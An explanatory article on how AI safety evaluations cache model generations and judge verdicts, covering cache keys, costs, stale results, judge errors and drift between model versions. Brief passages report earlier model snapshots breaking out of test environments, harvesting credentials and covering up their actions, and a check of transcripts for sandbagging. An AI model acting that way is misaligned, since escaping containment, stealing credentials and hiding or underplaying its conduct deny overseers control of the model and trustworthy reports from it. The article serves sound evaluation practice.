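# Caching model outputs and judge verdicts in AI safety evaluations

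## What a safety evaluation stores and why

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does things that its developer, a regulator or the public would not want, such as helping with a crime or deceiving its user. In most evaluations of language models, software sends the model a long list of prompts, collects the answers, and passes each one to a second program that decides whether it was acceptable. Generating and judging the answers takes time and money, so evaluation software often caches the answers, and sometimes the decisions too, which means it stores them and reuses them when the same request comes up again.

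Caching is an old and mostly harmless practice elsewhere in computing. A web browser, for example, keeps a copy of a logo to avoid downloading it twice. But a second request to a model may return a different answer, either because the model generates text partly at random or because the company that runs it has changed it in the meantime.

### From a request to a failure rate

Suppose an evaluator asks the *target model*, the model whose safety is being tested, to write an email that poses as the recipient's bank and asks for a password. The model's answer is a *generation*. It might be a refusal, a usable email, or a warning about fraud with a sample email attached. A *judge* then labels or scores the generation. Some judges are small classifiers that output a harmfulness score, and others are language models that follow a rubric, a page or two of instructions on what counts as helping.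 The judge's label, such as "complied" or "refused", is the *verdict*. After every prompt in the evaluation has been run and judged, the evaluator calculates the failure rate by dividing the number of "complied" verdicts by the number of generations. If 400 of 5,000 verdicts are "complied", the failure rate is 8%.

*Inspect* is an open-source framework that the UK government's AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs. An Inspect evaluation has a dataset of prompts, a solver that obtains an answer to each, and a scorer that grades the answers by text matching, with a model, or in some other way. In one of the standard model-graded scorers, the target model grades its own answers unless the user names another grader, so the answer and the verdict come from the same named model.

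The evaluator can store each generation as soon as it arrives and each verdict as soon as the judge returns it. The software can also save the entire run at the end. When the target model is an agent, it works through a task over many turns with tools such as a command line. Each turn is a separate call to the model, so the evaluator can store data at more points.

Many target models are *hosted models*, which users can access through a provider's service but whose weights and surrounding software they cannot inspect. The user calls an *endpoint*, which is an address plus a model name. Some names are *aliases*, which the provider may point at different versions over time. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed `gpt-daybreak-red-latest` as an alias for the security model `gpt-5.6-cyber`, to be moved as newer models came out. A *snapshot* is a version that the provider says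 it will keep fixed under one identifier, often with a date in it, as in `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`. Users can't reliably identify a snapshot by the form of its name, since the default snapshot on the page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is `gpt-6-astra`, with no date.

A model name also doesn't always identify the model that wrote the answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic sends many Claude Fable 5.2 queries to less capable models when its cybersecurity or biology safeguards flag them. Harmful requests are the most likely to trigger this fallback. Customers who call the model from their own software have to configure the fallback themselves.

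*Temperature* is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Raising it makes the model more likely to choose words other than the likeliest one. Because answers vary, evaluators often send the same prompt several times and count every answer. Inspect calls each pass through the dataset an *epoch*. If a model refuses to write the bank email in four epochs and writes it in the fifth, its failure rate on that prompt is 20%, whereas a single sample would have given either 0% or 100%.

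### Stored answers, prompt caching and logs

A *cache entry* is a stored generation or verdict that software returns in place of a new model call. The software compares each call with its stored entries using a *cache key*, the set of recorded inputs (model name, prompt, settings and so on) that must match. A match is a cache hit, and the software returns the stored text. On a miss, it calls the model and usually stores the result. An entry may also have an expiry time, after which the software no longer returns it. In Inspect, users turn on caching with the `--cache` option, and entries last a week by default, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Caching* explains. Users can set the expiry to anything from seconds to years, or turn it off. A judge model receives its prompts through the same kind of call as the target model, so the same cache can hold verdicts.

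Model providers also offer prompt caching, which stores the work of processing a prompt rather than the model's output. A model has to process its prompt before it writes anything, so when thousands of requests begin with the same long passage, the provider can save the result of processing that passage and reuse it. The model still writes a new answer every time. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists storage for five minutes or an hour, at 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, and reading the stored portion back costs a tenth of the normal price or less, depending on the model. In an example usage report from Inspect, 11,442 of 13,684 tokens (pieces of text, each about three-quarters of an English word) were read from the provider's cache, 1,711 were written to it, 22 were ordinary input, and 509 were new output. With a hit in Inspect's own cache, there would have been no call to the provider.

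So prompt caching cannot return an old refusal in place of a new response. It is easy to confuse with output caching, because Inspect controls prompt caching with `--cache-prompt` and output caching with `--cache`. An evaluator who turns off `--cache-prompt` to get fresh answers changes only the bill.

Inspect records every task it runs in a log file, which contains the prompt, output, reference answer and score of each sample, along with the model, settings and creation time, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*. If someone later corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the file keeps the earlier value and can record who changed it and why. The log remains evidence of what the target model answered at the time, whatever happens to the model afterwards.

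Users can also get new results from a finished log by *re-scoring* it, which means judging its generations again with the original scorer or a different one. In Inspect, the command for this is `inspect score`. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* shows four different judge models scoring one set of answers in a short loop. By default, Inspect saves the new verdicts alongside the old ones in a new file, although the user can choose to overwrite the old verdicts and the original file. Re-scoring reuses old generations, as a cache does, but the user has to name the log file and so will almost certainly notice the reuse. Once someone has switched a cache on, perhaps in a configuration file months earlier, every matching call returns stored text without a further decision from the user.

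### What reuse saves

The simplest reason to store generations is to save money, as a small example shows. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 harmful requests of about 200 tokens each for five epochs, producing 5,000 generations of about 600 tokens each. The target model is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Franzen, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The judge is OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). For each verdict, the judge's input is a 2,000-token rubric, the request and the answer, and its output is 100 tokens.

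The generations use 1 million input tokens ($8) and 3 million output tokens ($120), for a total of $128. The verdicts use 14 million input tokens ($28) and half a million output tokens ($5), for a total of $33. Rubrics are seldom right the first time, so suppose the evaluator revises this one ten times and rescores everything after each revision.

| | One run | Eleven runs, nothing stored | Eleven scorings of stored generations |
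|---|---|---|---|
| Generations | $128 | $1,408 | $128 |
| Verdicts | $33 | $363 | $363 |
| Total | $161 | $1,771 | $491 |

Storing the generations saves $1,280, or 72%. Storing the verdicts saves nothing here, because each revision of the rubric changes the judge's prompt and every lookup misses. Prompt caching would still reduce the cost of judging, though the judge would have to generate every verdict again. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives a price of $0.10 per million tokens for cached input to Sol. At that price, the repeated rubric would cost about $1 per scoring instead of $20, excluding any charge for storing it, and the whole scoring would cost about $14 instead of $33.

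These are modest sums for a laboratory or a government institute, and there are other ways to lower them. Anthropic's 50% discount on batch requests, for jobs that can wait, would bring the cost of the generations down to $64 a run. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which can judge whether text is harmful, is free, so storing its verdicts saves only time. But a model that reasons at length before it answers, or an agent that takes dozens of turns over one task, can use a hundred times as many tokens as the short answers assumed here, which would raise the $1,280 to something like $128,000.

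Measured savings look similar. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes a framework that spreads very large evaluations over many computers. In one test, Mitra sent 50,000 prompts to OpenAI's older GPT-4o and then changed the metrics three times. Storing the answers cut the total cost from $510 to $127.50 and the time from 20.4 minutes to 6.4. The cost fell by 75% because one round of calls replaced four. This saving also depended on using metrics that needed no paid calls, so each change cost $0 and took about 25 seconds. If a language model had been the judge, each change of rubric would have meant paying for another round of verdicts.

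Reusing stored outputs also saves the finished part of an interrupted run. Long runs can fail because of problems such as a lost connection or a provider's limit on requests per minute. Inspect writes a log even for a failed run, and its retry command carries over the finished samples and runs only the rest. It matches old samples with new ones by an identifier, so the matching fails if the user has shuffled the prompts without giving them fixed identifiers. Inspect detects only shuffles made with its own function. A run that crashes on Friday and resumes on Monday also combines answers from two different days into one failure rate, which matters only if the target model changed in between.

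The best reason to reuse stored generations, ahead of saving money, is that it isolates the effect of changing the scorer. Suppose one rubric gives a failure rate of 8% and a stricter one gives 11%. If the evaluator collected new generations in between, the rise could come from the stricter wording or from a different sample of answers, and telling which would take further work. Holding the generations fixed rules out the second explanation. The institute recommends caching when someone is still adjusting a scorer and wants "increased determinism". Mitra's framework goes further with a replay mode, which stops with an error when an answer isn't in the cache instead of calling the model, so no new answer can enter the comparison. Old answers do no harm here, because the evaluator is studying the judge and needs only realistic texts for it to read.

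### An old answer in a new run

The same stored answers become a problem when they are used to describe the target model as it is now, because each one records what the model said at an earlier time. The cache may well store that time. Mitra's cache records when it created each entry, and any cache with an expiry time has to track age. But the software returns an unexpired entry in the same form as a fresh reply and sends it to the judge in the same way.

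Suppose the evaluator sends the bank-email request on 2 November, using a model alias and a cache that never expires, and the target model refuses. Two weeks later the provider points the alias at a new version, which would write the email. On 1 December the evaluator runs the evaluation again. The name, prompt and settings all match, so the software returns the refusal from 2 November, the judge labels it "refused", and Inspect writes a log dated 1 December. The institute warns about this case and advises using explicitly versioned names. Similarly, if the provider had fixed a fault in November, the fault would still appear in the December results.

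A stored verdict can go stale in the same way when the judge changes, and the summary figures are little help in detecting it. If every generation and verdict comes from the cache, the December failure rate will exactly match November's. A perfectly stable target model could produce the same match, so the failure rate alone doesn't show whether the December run called the target model at all.

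## Which safety claims a stored result can support

The refusal stored on 2 November is still good evidence of how the target model answered that day. A claim about the model customers call in December also depends on several things the stored text can't show.

### The premises behind reuse

An evaluator who puts a stored result in place of a fresh one relies on some or all of these premises:

1. Same request: the entry answers the request that a new run would send, including its settings and tools.
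2. Representative sample: the stored generations reflect how the model usually behaves, and how often it does something else.
3. Same model: the model behind the endpoint today is the one the evaluator sampled.
4. Same verdict: the judge, given the stored generation again, would label it as before.
5. Relevant prompts: the prompts still test the risk in question.

A cache lookup succeeds only when the prompt hasn't changed, so it is easy to overlook that the same prompt can become less useful as a test. In its GPT-5 system card, a published account of the model and its safety tests, OpenAI wrote that recent models passed its standard test of disallowed content almost perfectly, so the test "no longer provides a useful signal" of small changes in safety. According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI built harder tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Attackers also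 change their methods, and for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests, which run over several exchanges, to keep up with them. A stored pass on the old prompts remains an accurate record, but it may reveal little about the risk.

None of the five premises requires the verdicts to be right. Suppose the judge labels an answer "refused" whenever it opens with a warning about fraud, even if a usable email follows, and 150 of the 5,000 generations have that form. The judge then reports 400 failures (8%) when there are 550 (11%). It makes the same mistake every time it reads those answers, so new verdicts from the same judge would be wrong in the same 150 places as the stored ones. The evaluator needs another standard, such as human labels, to find the error.

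Errors of this kind can be large. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had two language models judge the same answers from 21 open-weight models. The judges' estimates of how often each model refused harmless prompts had a correlation of 0.990, but their estimates of harmful compliance had a correlation of only 0.356. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of hate speech about different groups, one judge put the harmful compliance of Llama-3.1-8B at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. At least one of these figures is far off, and an evaluator who had cached only one judge's verdicts would not have seen the disagreement.

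The table shows which premises five common claims need. The last three claims also need verdicts that are correct, or close to it.

| Claim | Same request | Representative sample | Same model | Same verdict | Relevant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model scored 8% on 2 November | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| One scoring rule works better than another on these answers | Yes | No | No | Only for reused verdicts | No |
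| Model A is safer than model B | Yes | Yes, for both | For both, if the claim is about today | Yes | Yes |
| The deployed model is safe now | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its successor is safe | Yes | Yes | False by definition | Yes | Yes, for the successor too |

### Past scores and scoring rules

A claim about a model's score on a past date requires only that the log pair each answer with the right prompt and that the answers come from calls made on that date. A log dated 1 December can't support a claim about that day's score if a cache filled it with answers from November.

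*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett et al., 2026) examines what researchers can conclude from closed models, whose workings the provider keeps hidden. Past outputs are informative about a model only if its name still refers to the same stable system, and providers seldom give enough version information to confirm this. The paper concludes that findings reliably apply only to the particular executions a researcher tested. This severely limits most research, but it does not undermine a historical score, which describes only those executions.

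A stored result can support what Michaelov and colleagues call an existence proof. One stored phishing email shows that the model, as the provider served it that day, would write one, and a sceptic can check by reading it. A stored refusal doesn't show that the model wouldn't write one, because a model that refused once may comply on the next call. Stored failures therefore keep more of their value as evidence than stored passes do.

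Stored answers can also support a comparison of two scoring rubrics, provided the evaluator has an independent way to tell which is better. If one rubric gives 8% and the other 11%, that shows only that they differ. If people have labelled a few hundred of the answers, the evaluator can count which rubric agrees with the labels more often. The age of the answers matters only if the evaluator then uses the better rubric on a newer model. A rubric that scores flat refusals accurately may score long, partly helpful replies badly, and the mix of the two can change a lot between model versions.

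### Which of two models is safer

Some judge errors make absolute scores wrong but leave a comparison between models valid. If a judge misses a quarter of each model's harmful answers, the safer model still scores better. But judges seldom make errors at the same rate for both models. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judges disagreed mostly over partial disclaimers, indirect help and answers that opened with a safety warning. A judge that is lenient about such answers will favour whichever model writes more of them.

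Small samples can also make it impossible to tell which of two models is safer. On the harmful prompts in OR-Bench, a benchmark made mostly of harmless requests that look dangerous, Llama-3-8B complied with 0.30% and Llama-3.1-8B with 0.46%. The 95% margins of error were 0.42 and 0.52 percentage points, too large to rank the two models. A stored refusal rate on harmless prompts also can't replace a missing compliance rate on harmful ones. The two rates were almost unrelated across the 21 models, and Airavata refused 41% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts while complying with 12% of the harmful ones.

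An evaluator can compare a new model's score with an old model's stored score if the prompts, settings and judge are unchanged. When a developer updates its prompts, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 5, the stored score comes from a different test, and the evaluator has to run the old model again. That may be impossible with a hosted model, since providers retire old versions.

### Whether the deployed model is safe now

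This claim needs every premise, and the tested setup must also match the one people use. OpenAI ran its GPT-5.6 evaluations without system-level safeguards, the protections that surround the model in its products. That is a sensible way to learn how the model itself behaves, but the stored results don't describe what users of those products would experience.

Even "the deployed model" can be ambiguous. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, but users of its Codex and ChatGPT Work products stayed on the earlier versions. The system card distinguishes the versions by month, July or August. A stored result labelled only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could come from either version. OpenAI announced this change, but providers can also change a hosted model without saying so.

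An evaluator doesn't always need to run the test again, because even a fresh result only covers the model up to the end of the run. Suppose an evaluator discards the cache, re-runs all 5,000 samples on Monday 30 November and gets 8%. A colleague saves money by relying on results from 2 November, also 8%. The model didn't change between those dates, but on Tuesday morning the provider replaces it. Both evaluators now hold results for a model that nobody can call, and paying for the re-run taught the first evaluator nothing more about the new model.

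The objection is right that a fresh run also needs the "same model" premise, since the run can't show that the model stayed the same afterwards. But with a fresh run, the premise has to cover a much shorter gap. If a provider changes a model at unpredictable times, once every 60 days on average, the chance of at least one change is about 2% one day after the run, 39% after 30 days and 95% after 180. The colleague was lucky that nothing changed in November. Had the provider replaced the model on 16 November, Monday's run would have tested the replacement, while the stored results would have come from its predecessor.

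The thought experiment does show that a result is not valid simply because it is recent. The evaluator needs a reason to think that nothing relevant has changed since, and age is only a rough guide to that. A year-old result for an open-weight model can be better evidence than yesterday's result from an alias, if the evaluator still has the same weights and runs them with the same software on the same kind of hardware. A dated claim such as "8% on 30 November" remains true even after the model changes.

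### From one version to the next

Once the provider announces a new version, stored results are evidence about it only to the extent that it resembles the old one. The new version comes from the same developer and probably had similar training, so it may behave similarly. Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how similarly successive versions behave.

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to an older and a newer model from each of four commercial families. Twenty-six experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote the prompts to elicit help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half of the prompts were text only, and the rest combined text with an image. Human raters scored each answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), producing 82,256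 ratings. The attack success rate is roughly the share of ratings above 1.

| Older model → newer model | Attack success rate | Ratings of moderately harmful or worse | Stock refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 15% → 13% | 63% → 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 6% → 8% | 13% → under 2% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 53% → 43% | 2% → 1% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 27% | 31% → 40% |

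An evaluator who had carried the older Claude model's 9% forward would have reported less than half of the newer model's rate. For GPT the error would have depended on the kind of prompt. With images, attack success tripled from 9% to 27%, while on text-only prompts it slipped from 30% to 26%. (These are the figures in the study's main table of success rates; its running text gives lower ones for GPT-4o in one place.)

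The raters changed along with the models, though. Seventeen people rated the older models' answers and 12 rated the newer ones', apparently with no overlap. A stricter second group would have raised the rates of all four families, but two fell, so strictness alone can't explain the pattern. It could explain part of GPT's rise, which consists mostly of answers rated "mildly harmful". If only ratings of moderately harmful or worse count as failures, GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o, and Claude's rise shrinks from ten percentage points to between two and three. If the second group had also rated a few hundred of the older answers, their ratings would have shown how much the change of raters contributed.

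The last column of the table, the one that matters for scoring rules, shows that nearly two-thirds of the ratings for GPT-4o marked a stock refusal such as "I can't help with that", while almost none of those for GPT-5 did. Someone who tuned a rubric on GPT-4o's answers would have seen few answers of the kind GPT-5 gives.

Al Hasan and Biswas reached a more reassuring conclusion. They found refusal and compliance "more stable within model families than across them", and suggested that one version gives a reasonable picture of its family, at least among the generations they tested. Their main example is ToxiGen, where harmful compliance stayed at 0.11% or below for three generations of small Llama models. But rates that low leave little room for a difference to show. Refusals of harmless ToxiGen prompts varied more, from 6.6% for Llama-2-7B to 17.1% for Llama-3-8B and 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.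 On OR-Bench, the same three models refused 10.4%, 11.1% and 3.7% of harmless prompts, and harmful compliance in the small Qwen models fell from 4.3% to 0.2% over three generations. The family difference was also not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.07 for refusals and 0.14 for harmful compliance). Al Hasan and Biswas say their data can't establish whether the stability will last.

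The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Ford and colleagues' data, Pixtral has the highest attack success rate in both generations, followed by Qwen, GPT and Claude. Models in the same family do resemble each other, so an evaluator can use earlier results to guess which successors will need the closest attention. But the evaluator can't assume that a successor will have the same failure rate, because the rate can double while the order of the families stays the same.

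### Rules on repeating evaluations

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. A developer must carry out a full risk assessment before releasing a model, but need not duplicate parts of earlier assessments "that are still appropriate".

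The code has no general test for "still appropriate", but its grounds for updating a model's safety report are a fair guide. They include a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. A change in how people use the model can count, as can a serious incident involving it or a similar model. Developments that undermine the earlier tests or greatly improve on them can also count, so a result can expire even if the model hasn't changed. A developer that deliberately changes the model has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

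The developer must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The developer can tell whether the first exception applies because it knows what it has changed, but an outside evaluator with stored answers usually doesn't know this.

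A third exception comes closest to letting one model's results cover another. It applies when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has been through the full process or was on the market before the code appeared. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together, demonstrates the safety of the large one and applies similar protections to the medium one. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The developer must also run some tests on the new model, because it has to score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases. These benchmarks mainly measure capability,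 though, so they can miss a new model that is no more capable than the reference model but refuses less often.

In 2026, developers combine new tests with older evidence. While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots, including "helpful-only" ones without the usual training to avoid harm. It later had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check 1,000 stored transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities for refusals and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), according to the system card passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, a helpful-only snapshot, and the final model. Researchers reviewed the transcripts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged and found no explicit sandbagging.

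This is a good use of stored generations, because the question was whether something had gone wrong in those tests. It is weaker evidence about the model Anthropic released. Zero cases in 1,000 transcripts would normally rule out a rate much above 0.3%, but if the final model supplied only a quarter of them, its 250 transcripts rule out only rates above about 1.2%. Both figures assume that the judge misses no cases.

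Results from an early snapshot can also make the released model look worse than it is. *Overview*, an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that earlier versions broke out of their test environments, harvested credentials and covered up what they had done, and that the final model did these things far less often. Stored failures from those versions are a reason to test the final model for the same behaviour, but they can't show how often that model does it.

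Anthropic has also used its assessment of one model to support a conclusion about another. In July 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 based its conclusion partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing "very low" alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties. In September, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. If that doubt extends to Fable 5, the case for Opus 5 is weaker too, even though its stored results have not changed.

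## What a cache key identifies and what it leaves out

A cache compares keys to test only the first of the five premises behind reuse, that the stored entry answers the request a new run would send. A hit is correct if every input that can affect the answer is either in the key or constant. If one of these inputs changes and isn't in the key, the cache can return the answer to a different request, which is a false hit.

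A key can also include too much. If every chat message gets a new identifier and the key includes it, two copies of the same prompt never match. Inspect removed this identifier from its cache key in version 0.3.74, according to a copy of its changelog on Safety CLI. When in doubt, it is safer to include an input, because a missed match wastes money while a false hit puts a wrong answer into the results.

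### Inspect's key

The UK AI Security Institute lists five items in the key:

- The model name and base URL, which is the address of the server. Several companies may serve the same open-weight model under one name, and differences in their software and hardware can change its answers.
- The messages, including all earlier turns. For an agent, these contain the output of every tool it has used. A directory listing with a new timestamp changes the messages, so every later turn misses.
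- The epoch number. Without it, five epochs would return one answer five times. Users can remove it by setting `per_epoch=False`.
- The generation settings, such as temperature.
- The active tools, and a setting called `tool_choice` that can require or forbid their use. A model that can run commands may carry out a harmful request that it could otherwise only describe.

Users can also add their own labels, called scopes in Inspect. In the institute's example, a scope marks entries as belonging to the attacker in a red-team exercise, but it could also hold a software version or the name of a test campaign.

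The model name is the least reliable item in the key, because an alias can point to a new version. Even a name with a version number may be redirected. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), the institute's record of changes to Inspect, notes that the retired name `deepseek-v4-flash` now leads to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An evaluator who used the old name before and after the switch would have matching keys for two different models. Adding the name of the model that answered wouldn't help, because the software has to compute the key before it makes the call. The software can store that name with the entry for later inspection, but no key can record a change the provider makes to a model without renaming it.

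The list also omits the version of Inspect. The five items describe the evaluator's request, which Inspect translates into the form each provider expects, and that translation can change between versions. On 9 October 2026, Inspect began to apply `tool_choice="none"` for recent Claude models when the user had also set a reasoning effort. Before that, a model might have had access to tools that the evaluator had forbidden. Going by the listed items, an answer cached the day before the upgrade would still match the same request the day after. By default, cached answers expire after one week, which limits the problem, and including the version number in the scope would prevent it. Bernstein's *cache policy*, written for another agent tool, includes this protection because its key changes with the model, the adapter that connects to it, the code base and the set of tools.

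### What other harnesses record

Mitra's framework includes fewer fields in its key, which is the SHA-256 hash of the prompt, model, provider, temperature and maximum number of tokens. A hash function turns text of any length into a short code that changes completely if a single character of the text changes. As printed, the formula has no sample number, so repeated calls at a high temperature would all return the first answer. It also omits tools and reasoning effort. An evaluator who raised the reasoning effort to see whether the model became safer would get the cached low-effort answers and might conclude that effort makes no difference.

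The formula joins its five values end to end. If the code did this without separators, a temperature of 0.7 with a limit of 1,500 tokens and a temperature of 0.71 with a limit of 500 would both end in "0.71500" and share a key. Few people will use that pair of settings, and hashing a record with named fields avoids the problem. A more practical weakness is that Mitra's table of stored answers has columns for the prompt, model, provider and creation time but none for temperature, so someone reading it later can't tell which temperature produced an answer.

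The next table compares these two keys with five others. Two are from lmms-eval, a harness for models that take images and video as well as text. Its *Response Cache* describes both the current cache and an older one. Strands Agents' *Result Caching* covers a store for agent evaluations, and Microsoft's *Waza* is a tool for testing agent "skills", which are files of instructions. The entry for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source framework, comes from a copy of its code on Hugging Face. The last column follows from the documented keys and assumes that no other input has changed.

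| Harness | What identifies an entry | A change that would still return the old entry |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Model name and address, messages, epoch, settings, tools | New version of Inspect |
| Mitra's framework | Prompt, model, provider, temperature, token limit | Different tools or reasoning effort |
| Lmms-eval, current | Model, task name and configuration, document number, settings | Corrected text under the same document number |
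| Lmms-eval, older | Model, task name, document number | New prompt wording or temperature |
| Lm-evaluation-harness | Type and content of the request, in a file the user names | Different model, if the user names the same file |
| Strands Evals | Name of the test case | New prompt, model or agent |
| Waza | Evaluation settings, graders, task, model, supporting files | New wording in the skill file |

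The Strands key is the easiest to misuse. Suppose the evaluator makes the bank-email request more explicit but keeps the test case's name. The software finds the old result and doesn't run the agent. Each stored file contains both the old input and the old output, so the judge may well receive a prompt and an answer that match, and its verdict would look normal. Strands Agents recommends the store for running an agent once and then adjusting the evaluators, and a simple name is enough for that purpose.

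Waza stores the whole outcome of a test, including the grade, so its key has to cover the graders as well. It also switches caching off when an evaluation uses "prompt" or "behavior" graders, which Microsoft classes as non-deterministic. Behavior graders check things like how long the agent took. Waza applies this test only to the graders, so if a text pattern decides whether the agent passed, it caches the outcome even though the agent might act differently on the next run. Lmms-eval, by contrast, does not cache any answer generated at a temperature above zero, whatever the scorer. Most safety evaluations sample at such temperatures, so under that rule they would have no cache. Inspect's epoch number is a better solution because it gives each repeat its own entry. Promptfoo, another evaluation tool, also keeps separate entries for each repeat, which expire after 14 days by default.

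The gap in the waza row is more surprising, because neither published list of what invalidates its cache includes the skill file, which is what waza tests. Microsoft says that cached results become invalid when the evaluation settings, task definitions or supporting files change. The package documentation, pkg.go.dev's *cache* (2026), lists the same kinds of input plus the model. By those lists, an author who rewrote a skill and ran the tests again with `--cache` would see the old skill's results, unless the skill file was among the supporting files. *Waza*'s newer *CLI Commands* page describes an option to run the agent now and grade it later, which at least separates the agent's outputs from the grades.

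A cache can also sit outside the harness. Cloudflare's gateway passes requests to model providers and can store the replies under its own key, which includes the provider, endpoint and model. Running five epochs sends five identical requests, so a gateway with caching on could answer all five with one reply, even if the evaluator had turned off caching in Inspect. Cloudflare marks each reply as a hit or a miss in a response header, and Inspect has kept the headers of model calls since October 2026, so an evaluator can check whether a reply came from the gateway's cache.

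### The key a verdict needs

A verdict depends on more inputs than a generation does, because the judge has a version and settings of its own and a piece of code then turns its reply into a label. The key for a finished verdict therefore needs:

- the full text of the prompt and the generation, or a hash of it, because a sample number may refer to a new answer after a re-run
- the full text of the rubric and any other instructions to the judge
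- the reference answer, if there is one
- the judge's version and settings
- the version of the code that builds the judge's prompt and parses the reply, with any threshold it applies

A cache of model calls, such as Inspect's, automatically includes the rubric, reference answer and generation in its key because they are part of the judge's prompt. It also stores the judge's whole reply, so the parser runs again each time. A store of finished labels lacks both protections. Code from the Go project, for example, stores the results of policy checks under a key made from the checker's name and a hash of the policies, the text and the prompts, so editing a policy causes a miss but updating the checker doesn't unless its name also changes.

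Suppose an evaluator caches each label under a key made of the sample number, epoch, judge's name and rubric's file name. Under one line of the rubric, an answer counts as refused if it opens with a warning about fraud. As in the earlier example, the judge labels 400 of 5,000 generations "complied" and misses 150 that contain a usable email after the warning. The evaluator notices and changes the line so that a usable email counts as compliance whatever comes before it, but keeps the same file name. On the next run, all 5,000 lookups find a match, the software returns the old labels, and the failure rate is still 8%. The evaluator concludes that the new line made no difference. If the key had included the rubric's text, no lookup would have found a match, and a judge that followed the new line would have found 550 failures, or 11%.

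Adding data makes the error harder to recognise. If the evaluator collects 1,000 more generations of the same kind, the judge labels them under the new line and finds 110 failures. Adding the 400 stored failures gives 510 out of 6,000, or 8.5%, a rate neither version of the rubric would give.

The cache key should include the parsing code, because that code changes more often than one might expect. In September 2026, UK AISI fixed Inspect's multiple-choice scorer, which had marked correct letters as wrong when the model put them in brackets or bold type. The same month, it changed how a word-overlap score counts repeated words and warned that scores could rise or fall. In October, it fixed two scorers that gave full marks whenever the reference answer was empty after tidying. None of these scorers uses a language model, so a check for non-deterministic graders would pass them all, even though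 their results can change when someone edits the code.

The judge's name in a cache key can also be wrong. Until late September 2026, Inspect could use the wrong model as grader when an evaluator ran one task on several target models and hadn't named a judge. A key built from the evaluator's settings would have recorded the judge that should have graded the answers rather than the one that did. Storing the model name from the judge's reply would make such mix-ups easier to find.

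### Reusing answers to similar prompts

Unlike the caches described so far, which require an exact match, a *semantic cache* returns a stored answer when the new prompt is similar to an old one. It uses a small model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and treats two prompts as the same if their similarity exceeds a threshold. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) calls the resulting keys "fuzzy hashes". A fuzzy hash is meant to stay nearly the same when one character of the text changes, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely.

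This can work well for a help desk, where hundreds of customers ask the same question in different words. But safety evaluators often change the wording on purpose. They may ask for the bank email directly, then add that the user trains staff to recognise fraud, to see whether the model still refuses. The two prompts are close in meaning, so a semantic cache could return the first prompt's refusal for the second. The log would then record the second prompt as a failed attack, even though the model never received it.

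Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Query Similarity*, measured how often similarity leads to invalid reuse. They built 3,225 pairs of a stored answer and a new request. In 1,558 of them, a change in something such as the user's authorisation or the date made the stored answer invalid. Another 399 came from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse, and tested whether a stored refusal was still appropriate. They compared their method, SafeCache, with several others, including two that rely on a similarity threshold.

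| Method | Similarity threshold | Reused answers that were invalid | Requests that got a valid stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 0.70 | 21.2% | 43.4% |
| GPTCache | 0.90 | 10.4% | 39.7% |
| vCache | 0.95 | 6.0% | 38.6% |
| vCache | 0.99 | 0.8% | 38.5% |
| SafeCache (three settings) | Varies | 0.2–0.4% | 36.4–40.9% |

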